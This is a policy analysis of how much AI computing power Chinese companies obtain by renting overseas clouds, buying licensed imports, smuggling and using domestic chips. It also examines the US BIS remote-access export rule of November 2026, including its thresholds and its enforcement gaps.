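King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set a lower and an upper bound. The lower one, 670,000 H100e, comes from press reports of Chinese companies renting from particular cloud providers. The upper one, about 9 million, starts with all the leading AI chips in the world:

1. Companies sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips from 2022 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.
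2. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million.
3. Removing the computing power that cloud companies set aside for leading US AI developers leaves about 11 million.
4. Sorting through the remaining chips, including those of Nvidia customers that Epoch AI groups together as "Other", brings the number down to about 9 million.

The bounds are far apart because they are based on opposite assumptions about unreported rentals. The total would be 9 million only if Chinese companies rented every chip left at the end of this calculation, leaving none for the world's banks, universities, governments and smaller AI companies. The 670,000 figure is right only if journalists found all the important deals. Even as a minimum, it holds only if the chips in those deals were already running and Chinese customers were using them.

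King thinks the lower bound is closer to the truth if the press reports are accurate, which is the more reasonable view. ChinaTalk's median would mean that Chinese companies rented about 11 percent of the 9 million, which seems possible for a country with several large AI developers and few other ways to get Blackwells. King's lower bound is close to ChinaTalk's range, but this is weaker support than it seems because both relied on press reports, probably many of the same ones.

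Step 3 is also hard to get right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that OpenAI mainly uses Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic uses Google and Amazon, but neither company necessarily uses all of its providers' capacity. A mistake about their share directly changes the upper bound but doesn't affect the lower bound.

Better data would have to come from the cloud companies or from governments. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much computing power AI developers use, but so far it covers only American developers. The US government may also have lacked this data, since Stanciuc reports that BIS's enforcement staff did not start listing the countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely until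 the summer of 2026.

Both estimates date from the spring, and capacity kept growing afterwards. The Nusajaya campus alone added about 300,000 H100e between April and October, although some or all of that may serve other customers. Rentals had probably passed a million H100e by the autumn, but that is a guess based on the market's direction.

### Does distance rule out large training runs?

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use the rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over a distance. If that were right, rented compute would do much less to reduce the need for Chinese-made chips in frontier work. A reader objected in the comments that the distance between China and a foreign data centre shouldn't hinder training.

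Chinese companies can train models on chips abroad because the delays that slow training are those between chips, and a dedicated cluster puts the chips close together. The engineers can be anywhere, since they don't need to respond to each step. Training also runs for days or weeks without rapid communication with users, so companies can put the data centres thousands of miles away and choose a site for its cheap power and land, as Fortune (2025) reports of Malaysia. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia.

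ChinaTalk's claim would make more sense if it referred to all the rented chips together. A million H100e spread across Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan and Norway can't easily train one model, because the chips would have to exchange results over long and comparatively slow connections. But no company needs all of them for a single training run. The number of chips a company can get in one place matters more, and INF Tech's 2,300 are a much tighter limit than a cluster the size of the one at Nusajaya.

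Distance matters more for inference, where a user is waiting. Bisnow's *Nvidia Earnings Show Strong But Shifting Data Center Demand* notes that companies prefer to put inference data centres near their users, but the delay is small for a chatbot. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, and Johor is 4,500 kilometres from Beijing, so a signal needs at least 45 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip generating 100 tokens a second produces four or five in that time. Real cables are longer and add further delay, but a chatbot user mostly notices it once, before the answer begins. The delay is a bigger problem for live conversation and for AI agents that send many requests one after another.

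### Chinese rules on sending data abroad

The same reader suggested that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were probably a bigger obstacle than latency. China requires companies to pass a government security review before sending some kinds of data abroad, including large amounts of personal information. How much this limits a company depends on what it wants to use the rented chips for.

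Most of the text used to train a new model comes from public websites, books and computer code, and much of it is already outside China. A company can also train a model on mathematics and programming problems without using customer data. The rules are more likely to restrict a company when it uses records of Chinese users' conversations to improve a model, or answers those users' questions from a foreign data centre, since each question may contain personal information.

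This makes rented chips most useful for training on public data and for serving people outside China. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has a very large number of foreign users, so it can use rented chips for inference without moving Chinese users' data. A company whose customers are mostly in China has less use for inference capacity in Norway, because it still has to run its service on chips at home, where it can use Huawei's Ascends or whatever Nvidia chips it has managed to get.

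### Long contracts and the risk of losing access

A long contract guarantees a supply of chips and fixes the price, which has been valuable recently because rental prices have risen. But the chips become outdated. A company that signed a seven-year contract for H100s when they were new would still be paying for them several chip generations later, unless the contract allowed an upgrade.

No contract can protect the customer if the law changes. Tencent rents from American, Japanese and British companies, and ByteDance has capacity in at least three countries. Using several providers and countries reduces the risk that one host government or provider will end the service. It helps much less against changes to US export rules, which can apply to Nvidia's chips in any country.

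The cloud companies and their lenders share this risk, since they have paid for chips and buildings in the expectation of future Chinese payments. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. After the US restrictions in November, investors and lenders began to reconsider projects that depended on Chinese demand, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). Landlords may find other tenants while chips are scarce, but a cloud company that borrowed against a contract with a Chinese customer could lose its main source of income.

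If a Chinese company lost access to a rented cluster, the damage would depend on how much of its work it had already copied to China. A finished model's weights can be transferred within minutes, and engineers normally save copies of an unfinished model during training. The company would therefore keep the models it had already trained but lose the computing power for its next one. Few Chinese companies could replace tens of thousands of Blackwells with chips available in China.

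## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access

On 19 November 2026, BIS began requiring US export licences for most large chip rentals by Chinese companies. Its controls had previously depended on where a chip was going and which company was getting it. Sellers and data-centre operators now also have to consider who will use the chip over a network.

BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can send comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS may change the details afterwards.

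### Which chips and customers the rule covers

The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any overseas data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a Chinese company. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, so ByteDance can't avoid the rule by signing through a subsidiary in Singapore, as it did with Nscale in Norway. The same restriction applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

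The requirement applies if the seller knows that the chips will serve such customers. US export rules treat awareness of a high probability that something is so as knowledge of it, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects chip sellers and data centres to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners.

BIS will review applications case by case, so it may approve some of them. This policy is more lenient than the presumption of denial that BIS applies to sales of the same chips to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. In principle, ByteDance is still more likely to get approval to rent a cluster in Malaysia than to buy one.

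The rule regulates the chips, not the rental itself. BIS took the view in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Wiley thinks the new rule narrows that position considerably but does not completely overturn it.

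A company may also need a licence long after the original shipment. Suppose a Japanese cloud company imported 5,000 H200s for local carmakers and later leases 2,000 of them to Tencent. The chips don't move, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Japan, so the cloud company needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company that has the chips took no part in the original sale. Without this provision, a cloud company could import chips for one customer and lease them to a Chinese one a month later. The provision may draw legal challenges because BIS has traditionally controlled the movement of goods.

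BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. It argues that they don't pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance could benefit a lot, since TikTok depends on such a system. The exception will be hard to police because a company can switch the same Nvidia chips from running a recommender to training a language model.

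### How the threshold of 12 million works out in chips

BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million aggregate TPP, meaning the TPP of all the relevant chips added together. In H200s and B300s, this comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222 B300s

A data centre can provide up to 757 H200s without a licence. Using the higher estimate of 56,000 TPP per B300, the limit is about 214 B300s. In servers of eight chips, the limit is about 95 H200 servers or 28 B300 servers.

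The table compares the threshold with some actual and planned clusters. It counts a B200 as 2.5 H100e, or about 39,600 TPP, and a GB300 as a B300.

| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's 2,304 B200s from Nscale in Norway | 91 million | 8 |
| Tencent's planned 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia | 324 million | 27 |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud company | 594 million | 49 |
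| Tencent's 100,000 chips from Oracle, if they are H100s | 1.6 billion | 132 |
| One of the largest data centres, with 400,000 B200s | 15.8 billion | 1,300 |

The computing power a company can rent at one site without a licence is too little to train a frontier model. A training run that takes a month on 100,000 H100s would take about 11 years on 758, even if the smaller cluster worked just as efficiently. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells amount to nearly eight times the threshold, and Tan considered them far too few to train a new leading model.

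The threshold leaves more room for inference. TPP doesn't include memory bandwidth, so how many users a data centre can serve within the limit depends heavily on the chip. The 757 H200s have a combined bandwidth of about 3,600 terabytes per second, while 222 B300s have about 1,800. A provider that wants to serve Chinese customers without a licence would do better with the older H200, at least for decode.

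Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts "linked" data centres together, so operators can't get around the limit by dividing one cluster between several buildings. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

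It is also unclear whether BIS counts each customer separately or adds them together. Its summary of the rule refers to data centres that supply "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, but its explanation of the new control refers to "an entity". If each customer had its own allowance, ten unrelated Chinese start-ups could each rent 750 H200s in the same building, but if BIS counts them together, they would have to share one allowance. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up access as important subjects for public comments.

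### Licences for five countries

Separately, BIS now requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. It sees a higher than normal risk in these countries that the chips will be diverted to unauthorised buyers. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

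Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent don't need this country licence. In return, they send the government monthly reports on the chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This exemption doesn't cover the remote-access licence, so Oracle can ship chips to Malaysia for an American customer but needs permission to give ByteDance remote access to them.

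| Cloud company and location | Licence to bring in the chips | Licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (US) in Malaysia | No | Yes |
| Aolani (Singapore) in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Nscale (UK) in Indonesia | Yes | Yes |
| Nscale (UK) in Norway | No | Yes |

The two requirements work best together. If BIS had restricted only the five countries, Chinese customers could have moved to Norway or Japan. If it had restricted only remote access, a cloud company in Malaysia could have imported chips for supposedly local customers, and BIS would have had little chance to check this before the chips arrived. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies an advantage in Southeast Asia, since local competitors have to wait for a licence even if they have no Chinese customers.

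### Existing contracts and the February deadline

Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November. BIS warns that those without one will "face future export restrictions". The requirement covers rentals that probably amounted to about a million H100e when the rule came out.

The provider must have obtained the licence by the deadline, not just applied for it, so a provider that applied in December could miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide. Its other options are to reduce its Chinese customers' share of the chips to below the threshold or to end the contract. Oracle's five-year agreement with Tencent therefore depends on BIS's willingness to license it. Shipments already on their way get a separate 30-day grace period if they meet certain conditions.

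Lawyers also disagree with BIS about whether some of the earlier arrangements were legal. Morrison Foerster describes several of the rule's statements on this as "significant but contestable". The data centres can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which they had good reason to read as permission to rent to anyone US law didn't specifically exclude.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can cite an older requirement for a licence to ship advanced chips to other countries "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS's example in that regulation is a Chinese cloud provider with a site abroad. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) emphasised that the requirement was still in force and that exporters had to keep applying for licences.

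Much of the dispute is probably over what "for" means. Chips that Alibaba buys for its own data centre in Malaysia are clearly for Alibaba. Nscale already had a contract with ByteDance when it borrowed money to buy 2,304 B200s, so BIS could argue that those chips were for ByteDance, although Nscale owned them. The argument would be much weaker if a Chinese company used chips in a shared fleet for a few weeks.

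Under the May guidance, genuine data centre operators that otherwise followed the rules didn't have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. This gave them some reassurance, because US rules can penalise a company for using or servicing a chip that it knows someone exported illegally. But the guidance didn't declare the original shipments legal. If BIS decides that a supplier should have had a licence in 2025, a new licence for the data centre in 2027 won't necessarily protect the supplier from a penalty.

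### From the August review to the rule

The events that led to the rule began in July 2026, when Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close to the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in benchmark tests. A White House official then accused Moonshot of using illegally obtained chips. According to Stanciuc, the official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began a review.

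They drew up one list of countries where black markets supplied restricted Nvidia chips to China, a routine matter for export enforcement, and another of countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely, which was generally legal. The Commerce Department had earlier shelved several draft rules, including one to restrict sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in 2025 to extend US export controls to remote access. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that the House had passed the bill by mid-November, but it still needed the Senate's approval. Even with the rule in force, the act would be useful because it would give BIS clear authority over the rental itself, so the agency would depend less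 on treating a new customer as a transfer of chips. An administration can also withdraw a rule much more easily than it can repeal a law.

Nvidia set its own limit before the government did. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) cites an early November Financial Times report that Nvidia was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the condition as a share of revenue. The share of services and the share of revenue could differ if Chinese customers pay more for the same chips.

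Nvidia communicated the condition verbally through its sales staff and regional offices and applied it to customers everywhere, not only in Asia, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) adds that the condition covered new contracts and that it was unclear how binding it was.

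Nvidia's condition would have restricted Nscale if ByteDance was the customer that provided 52 percent of Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026. But the condition was far looser than the rule that followed. It would have let a cloud company with 48,000 B300s rent about 23,500 of them to Chinese companies, more than 100 times the number that BIS now allows without a licence.

Chinese companies could see that stricter controls might be coming. On 12 November, The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), citing three unnamed people, reported that companies were rushing to reserve capacity abroad. A major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to secure Nvidia chips, other companies had contacted data-centre operators, and smaller AI developers were considering approaching providers in Southeast Asia. A reservation made that week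 would have been of little use without a licence, because the rule doesn't exempt contracts signed before it came out.

Around the same time, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people who said the rule was nearly ready. ABC News notes that it came out the week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

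### Why the rule is likely to restrict large rentals

The strongest evidence so far comes from chip suppliers. Within ten days of the announcement, sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) that they wouldn't supply any chips if part of the capacity went to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to CNBC. This condition is stricter than the rule, which allows rentals below the threshold and lets providers apply for a licence above it.

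Nvidia also began requiring neoclouds to list their customers and how much capacity each customer needed before it allocated any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to The Information and adds that Nvidia declined to comment. The lists should make it harder for a seller to claim later that it didn't know who would use the chips.

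Suppliers have good reason to be cautious. While demand for Nvidia chips exceeds supply, they lose little by turning away a cloud company with Chinese customers, because they can sell to someone else. Penalties for breaking the rule could cost them far more. The cloud company also has reason to be cautious, because it needs new chips every year to stay competitive and could lose its entire supply over one Chinese contract.

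Clusters large enough to train a frontier model are also hard to hide, and few providers can supply them. BIS can notice a campus with 100,000 chips in Malaysia without monitoring every server there, but it still has to find out who is using the chips.

Small rentals can't make up for the loss of large ones. To replace a million H100e without exceeding the threshold at any site, Chinese companies would need about 1,300 separate, unlinked data centres. Even then, they couldn't combine the chips efficiently to train a single model.

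### Where the rule may fail

The cloud company may not know whether the customer that signed its contract is the one using the chips. A reseller in Singapore with no visible Chinese owner could lease 2,000 B300s and let a company in Shanghai use them. The rule covers indirect access, so this would be illegal without a licence, but BIS would have to trace the real user through the reseller's accounts or network traffic. Smaller rentals spread over several resellers would be even harder to find.

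The political will to enforce the rule is uncertain too. Treasury and National Security Council officials wrote it, but the Commerce Department has to process the licences and investigate violations. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* repeats a Wall Street Journal quote from McGuire, who inferred from the unusual wording of the press release that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". If he is right, the department could weaken the rule by approving many applications or investigating few cases.

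The White House may also want the flexibility to grant licences as part of a trade deal. It could do so without changing the rule, because BIS decides each application separately. BIS announced the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year.

American policy is not very consistent. By May, BIS had approved 150,000 H200s for Tencent to buy and use in China, almost 200 times the number that a data centre in Norway can rent to Tencent without a new licence. John Moolenaar, the House committee chairman who opposed selling the H20, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to China. That is true of Blackwell, which the administration still won't license for China, but any sizeable cluster of H200s would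 also exceed the rule's threshold, and BIS has approved those chips for sale to Tencent.

#### Older chips

The rule applies only to chips above BIS's performance thresholds, so it excludes some older chips. The H20 falls below the thresholds, so a data centre abroad can apparently rent out any number of H20s without this licence, though Nvidia no longer makes the chip. The rule does cover the A100, which dates from 2020. Each A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so a data centre could provide about 2,400 of them before reaching the limit.

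Newer chips already installed pose a bigger problem. BIS can block a shipment before it leaves, but it can't easily remove a B200 from a rack in Malaysia. A provider that plans to expand will take the threat of future export restrictions seriously, but one that exists mainly to serve a single Chinese customer and has already bought all the chips it needs might ignore the deadline. BIS could then put it on the Entity List, which would cut it off from American parts and support, but the chips might keep working for years.

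Data centres inside the United States also seem exempt, because installing a chip there isn't an export and BIS wrote the restrictions for overseas sites. If capacity elsewhere becomes scarce enough, some Chinese companies may use US data centres despite the greater risk of US surveillance.

#### Suppliers outside the United States

The rule covers the chip whatever its owner's nationality, so a Chinese customer can't avoid it by switching to a British, Japanese or Malaysian cloud company. BIS usually exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster points out that the agency removed that exemption for this rule. The rule therefore still covers an Nvidia chip installed in a server built in Taiwan.

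Buying chips from a foreign designer is not much easier. BIS kept a worldwide rule that extends its controls to many chips made abroad with American technology. TSMC and other leading manufacturers depend on that technology, so the rule covers most chips that could compete with Nvidia's.

The main alternative is to use Chinese-designed chips in data centres abroad. Alibaba already runs its own sites in Malaysia, and the remote-access rule doesn't stop it from shipping Chinese chips there. But Chinese designers can't meet demand at home, so sending chips to Malaysia would leave fewer for use in China.

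### Responses in Asia

The clearest responses in the weeks after the announcement came from companies and investors. Malaysia probably has the most to lose, and some investors there were already reconsidering their projects.

BIS also threatens host countries with import restrictions, further licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the US export control system if they tolerate evasion. A country that lost access to Nvidia chips for all its data centres would lose far more than it earns from renting chips to Chinese customers, so the threat could work if officials believe that Washington will carry it out.

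Singapore had begun to act on suspected smuggling before the rule. In November, its government confirmed it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. ABC News also reports that Singaporean police helped American agents inspect the company's premises in 2025. Both cases concern the movement of servers, which customs records can help trace. To enforce the remote-access rule, BIS would need host governments to help find out who is using servers that haven't moved, including at companies that bring in jobs and investment.

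## How much each source contributes

Rented overseas compute, which the November rule threatens, was probably the largest of the four sources. In ChinaTalk's April 2026 tally, it supplied slightly more than Chinese-designed chips did. Foreign chips, whether licensed, smuggled or rented, supplied about two thirds of the total.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
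| Rented overseas compute | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Licensed imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 | 100% |

ChinaTalk is most confident about licensed imports because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose accounts give a good idea of their sales to China. Nearly half of this computing power comes from the H20 and a quarter from the H800. The A100, which Chinese companies could buy freely until October 2022, adds 62,000 H100e, the A800 adds 38,000 and AMD's chips add 22,000. ChinaTalk left out the H200 because orders for it were still unconfirmed.

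Huawei's chips supply most of the Chinese-designed computing power. About 650,000 Ascend 910Cs supply 499,000 H100e, and 600,000 of the older 910Bs supply 202,000 H100e. Nine other designers together add 204,000 H100e. Alibaba's T-Head has sold 470,000 chips, almost three quarters as many as there are 910Cs, but they supply only a seventh as much computing power as the 910Cs.

The range for the total is probably too wide. Its limits match the sums of the four low figures (1.75 million) and the four high figures (4.8 million), so the total would reach either limit only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million is more realistic. ChinaTalk also doesn't subtract failed chips, so the number of working chips is somewhat lower.

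### Checking the total against demand

ChinaTalk's second article estimated demand from the work that Chinese AI systems do, and concluded that inference keeps about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Businesses that build AI models into their own software use about 50,000 of these, and recommender systems use 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial applications use another 45,000, though ChinaTalk trusts this figure least. Serving about 300 million casual chatbot users takes only about 1,000.

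From there, the calculation has three steps:

1. About 55 percent of the inference chips in service are processing requests at any moment, so 237,000 busy H100e require 431,000 in service.
2. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year, a figure ChinaTalk built up from DeepSeek's published numbers for its V3 model. A training chip works for about four months a year at 80 percent utilization, or 2,336 hours, so training requires 128,000 H100e.
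3. Together that makes about 558,000 H100e. ChinaTalk assumes that only 20 percent of all the AI chips China has acquired are in use at a given moment, and 558,000 ÷ 0.2 is 2.8 million.

This is almost exactly the total from the supply count, and the two writers didn't compare results until they had finished. But the third step seems to count idle chips twice. The 431,000 H100e already include inference chips waiting for requests, and the 128,000 include training chips that are idle for eight months of the year. At a given moment, about 237,000 H100e are in use for inference and 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 20 percent gives only 1.4 million. To get 2.8 million, the share of chips in use would have to be about 10 percent, the lowest value ChinaTalk considers plausible. The agreement between the two articles is therefore weak evidence that the total is right.

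According to a Chinese government speech, the country had 1,590,000 petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, as Chinese official totals usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. That is close to the 1.8 million total for ChinaTalk's three sources of chips inside China, though it's unclear whether officials counted smuggled chips.

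### Two ways to estimate smuggling

ChinaTalk's figure for smuggled chips combines estimates for two years. For 2024, it used a median of 140,000 chips from Grunewald and Fist's work for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, and counted each chip as one H100e. For 2025, its own simulation produced a median of 312,000 H100e. The simulation is very sensitive to new evidence. Its median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia chips worth about $2.5 billion.

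Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher total for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It makes two estimates, one from the chips that left legal supply chains and one from the chips on sale in China. The two should roughly agree, because nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages.

The diversion estimate starts with 12 cases from indictments and press investigations. They involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90 percent of that total. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the figure for that case comes from the difference.

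Epoch AI then lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raises it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The increase has the larger effect. Epoch AI's central assumption is that journalists and the authorities have found 25 percent of the diverted computing power, so each known chip represents four. But it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, and at 10 percent each known chip would represent ten. The 25 percent is partly based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a good guide to chip smuggling. The resulting median is 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

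The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI allows for 38 to 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 18 percent of smuggled chips bypass these sellers, which raises the figure to about 145,000. In the full simulation, sellers differ in size, so a few very large ones can raise the total. The simulation allows for especially large sellers during the H20 restriction in 2025, when one company reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. For both years combined, the median resale estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

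To combine the two estimates, Epoch AI repeatedly takes a random value from each and averages them, giving diversion more weight because the indictments contain specific quantities. The result, 660,000, is nevertheless closer to the resale figure because both estimates have a long tail of very high values. Averaging a very high value with an ordinary one still gives a high number, which raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, which is reasonable if the estimates are independent. But some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the true range is probably wider than the published one.

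ChinaTalk and Epoch AI disagree more about the computing power of the smuggled chips than about their number. Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips had been smuggled by the end of 2025, 23 percent more than ChinaTalk's 378,000, but its estimate of their total computing power, in H100 equivalents, is 47 percent higher. Epoch AI thinks Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed.

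Trade statistics offer some independent support for Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap represents the same mix of chips as in the Super Micro case, about 180,000 H100e came through Malaysia alone, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

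Later evidence points to a much larger trade in 2026. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, write that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. They don't convert this to computing power. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws about twice its chips' rated power. If the 1.5 gigawatts cover whole data centres, they could power about 1.1 million H100s, or about 750,000 B200s with the computing power of 1.9 million H100s.

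Nanos and colleagues also find at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in 2026 trade statistics. At Super Micro prices, that would be about 620,000 H100e, almost as much as Epoch AI estimates for the previous two years combined. The customs category includes ordinary servers, but the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server suggests many of these shipments contained AI chips. If so, the April count of smuggled chips is well out of date.

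### China's share of the world's AI computing power

Estimates of China's share of the world total range from 5 to 14 percent, mostly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Chinese-designed chips | Licensed imports | Smuggled chips | Rented compute | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner | Huawei only | Yes | No | No | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, by location | Yes | Yes | Probably some | No | About 10% |
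| ChinaTalk, by user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 14% |

Epoch AI's ownership figure is for the end of 2025, when companies had sold about 20 million H100e of leading AI chips worldwide. In ChinaTalk's count, Huawei's chips and licensed imports add up to 1.16 million H100e, or just under 6 percent of that total. The two sources agree largely because ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch AI.

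The ownership data also cover only chips that Nvidia and other designers have recorded as sold. Most of the H200s that piled up in Hong Kong during 2026 were unsold Nvidia stock, so they wouldn't count as Chinese even if they were meant for Chinese buyers.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. Customs records can reveal some smuggled chips, as the Malaysian figures show, but a chip in Johor that a Chinese company rents counts towards Malaysia. ChinaTalk's figures for the three sources of chips inside China add up to 9 percent of the 20 million, or 10 percent with Epoch AI's higher estimate for smuggling.

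Adding rentals brings the share to 14 percent. This is the best of the three measures of what Chinese companies can use, but it depends on the least certain number in the count.

These percentages go out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than all companies sold from 2022 to 2025. If the Chinese total stayed at 2.84 million, its share would fall from 14 percent to less than 7 percent by the end of 2026.

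Excluding smuggled and rented chips can also change which supplier ranks first. In April, Epoch AI wrote that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia over the past year as the main source of AI computing power in China. That is true of recorded sales. But Huawei shipped roughly 550,000 H100e in 2025, while Epoch AI's median estimate for Nvidia chips smuggled that year is 480,000 H100e, and Nvidia also sold H20s legally until April 2025. Nvidia may therefore have supplied about as much computing power as Huawei inside China, and more if rented chips are included.

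### The domestic share

ChinaTalk's medians give these results, in thousands of H100e:

- With everything counted: 904 ÷ 2,842 = 32 percent.
- Without rented compute: 904 ÷ 1,816 = 50 percent.
- With 880,000 licensed H200s added: 904 ÷ 3,722 = 24 percent.
- With all 910Cs treated as foreign-made: 405 ÷ 2,842 = 14 percent.

Chinese-designed chips supplied about a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies in the spring of 2026. If the companies lost all their rentals, they would have 36 percent less computing power, but the domestic share would rise to 50 percent. A rising domestic share therefore does not always mean that Chinese chipmakers are doing better.

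The H200 scenario assumes that Nvidia delivers about as many chips as BIS had approved by May. Nvidia had actually sold at most about 130,000 by late October, which lowers the domestic share only from 32 to 30 percent.

The 14 percent is a rough bound on how much of the computing power came from DUV-made chips. Nobody outside Huawei knows how many 910C dies came from TSMC, so the calculation excludes all 910Cs from the Chinese-designed chips but keeps them in the total. Some 910Cs contain dies from SMIC, which would raise the DUV-made share. But McGuire notes that TSMC also made dies for the 910B. Excluding all 910Bs as well leaves 204,000 H100e, or 7 percent, which is possible because TSMC made enough dies for all the chips of both models. Foreign factories may also have made some of the other designers' chips, which would lower the share further.

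#### How much the ranges matter

The table shows how the 32 percent changes when one source moves to the end of its range and the others stay at their medians.

| Source that changes | Domestic share at its low estimate | Domestic share at its high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 22% | 36% |
| Licensed imports | 33% | 31% |
| Smuggled chips | 35% | 24% |
| Rented overseas compute | 37% | 25% |

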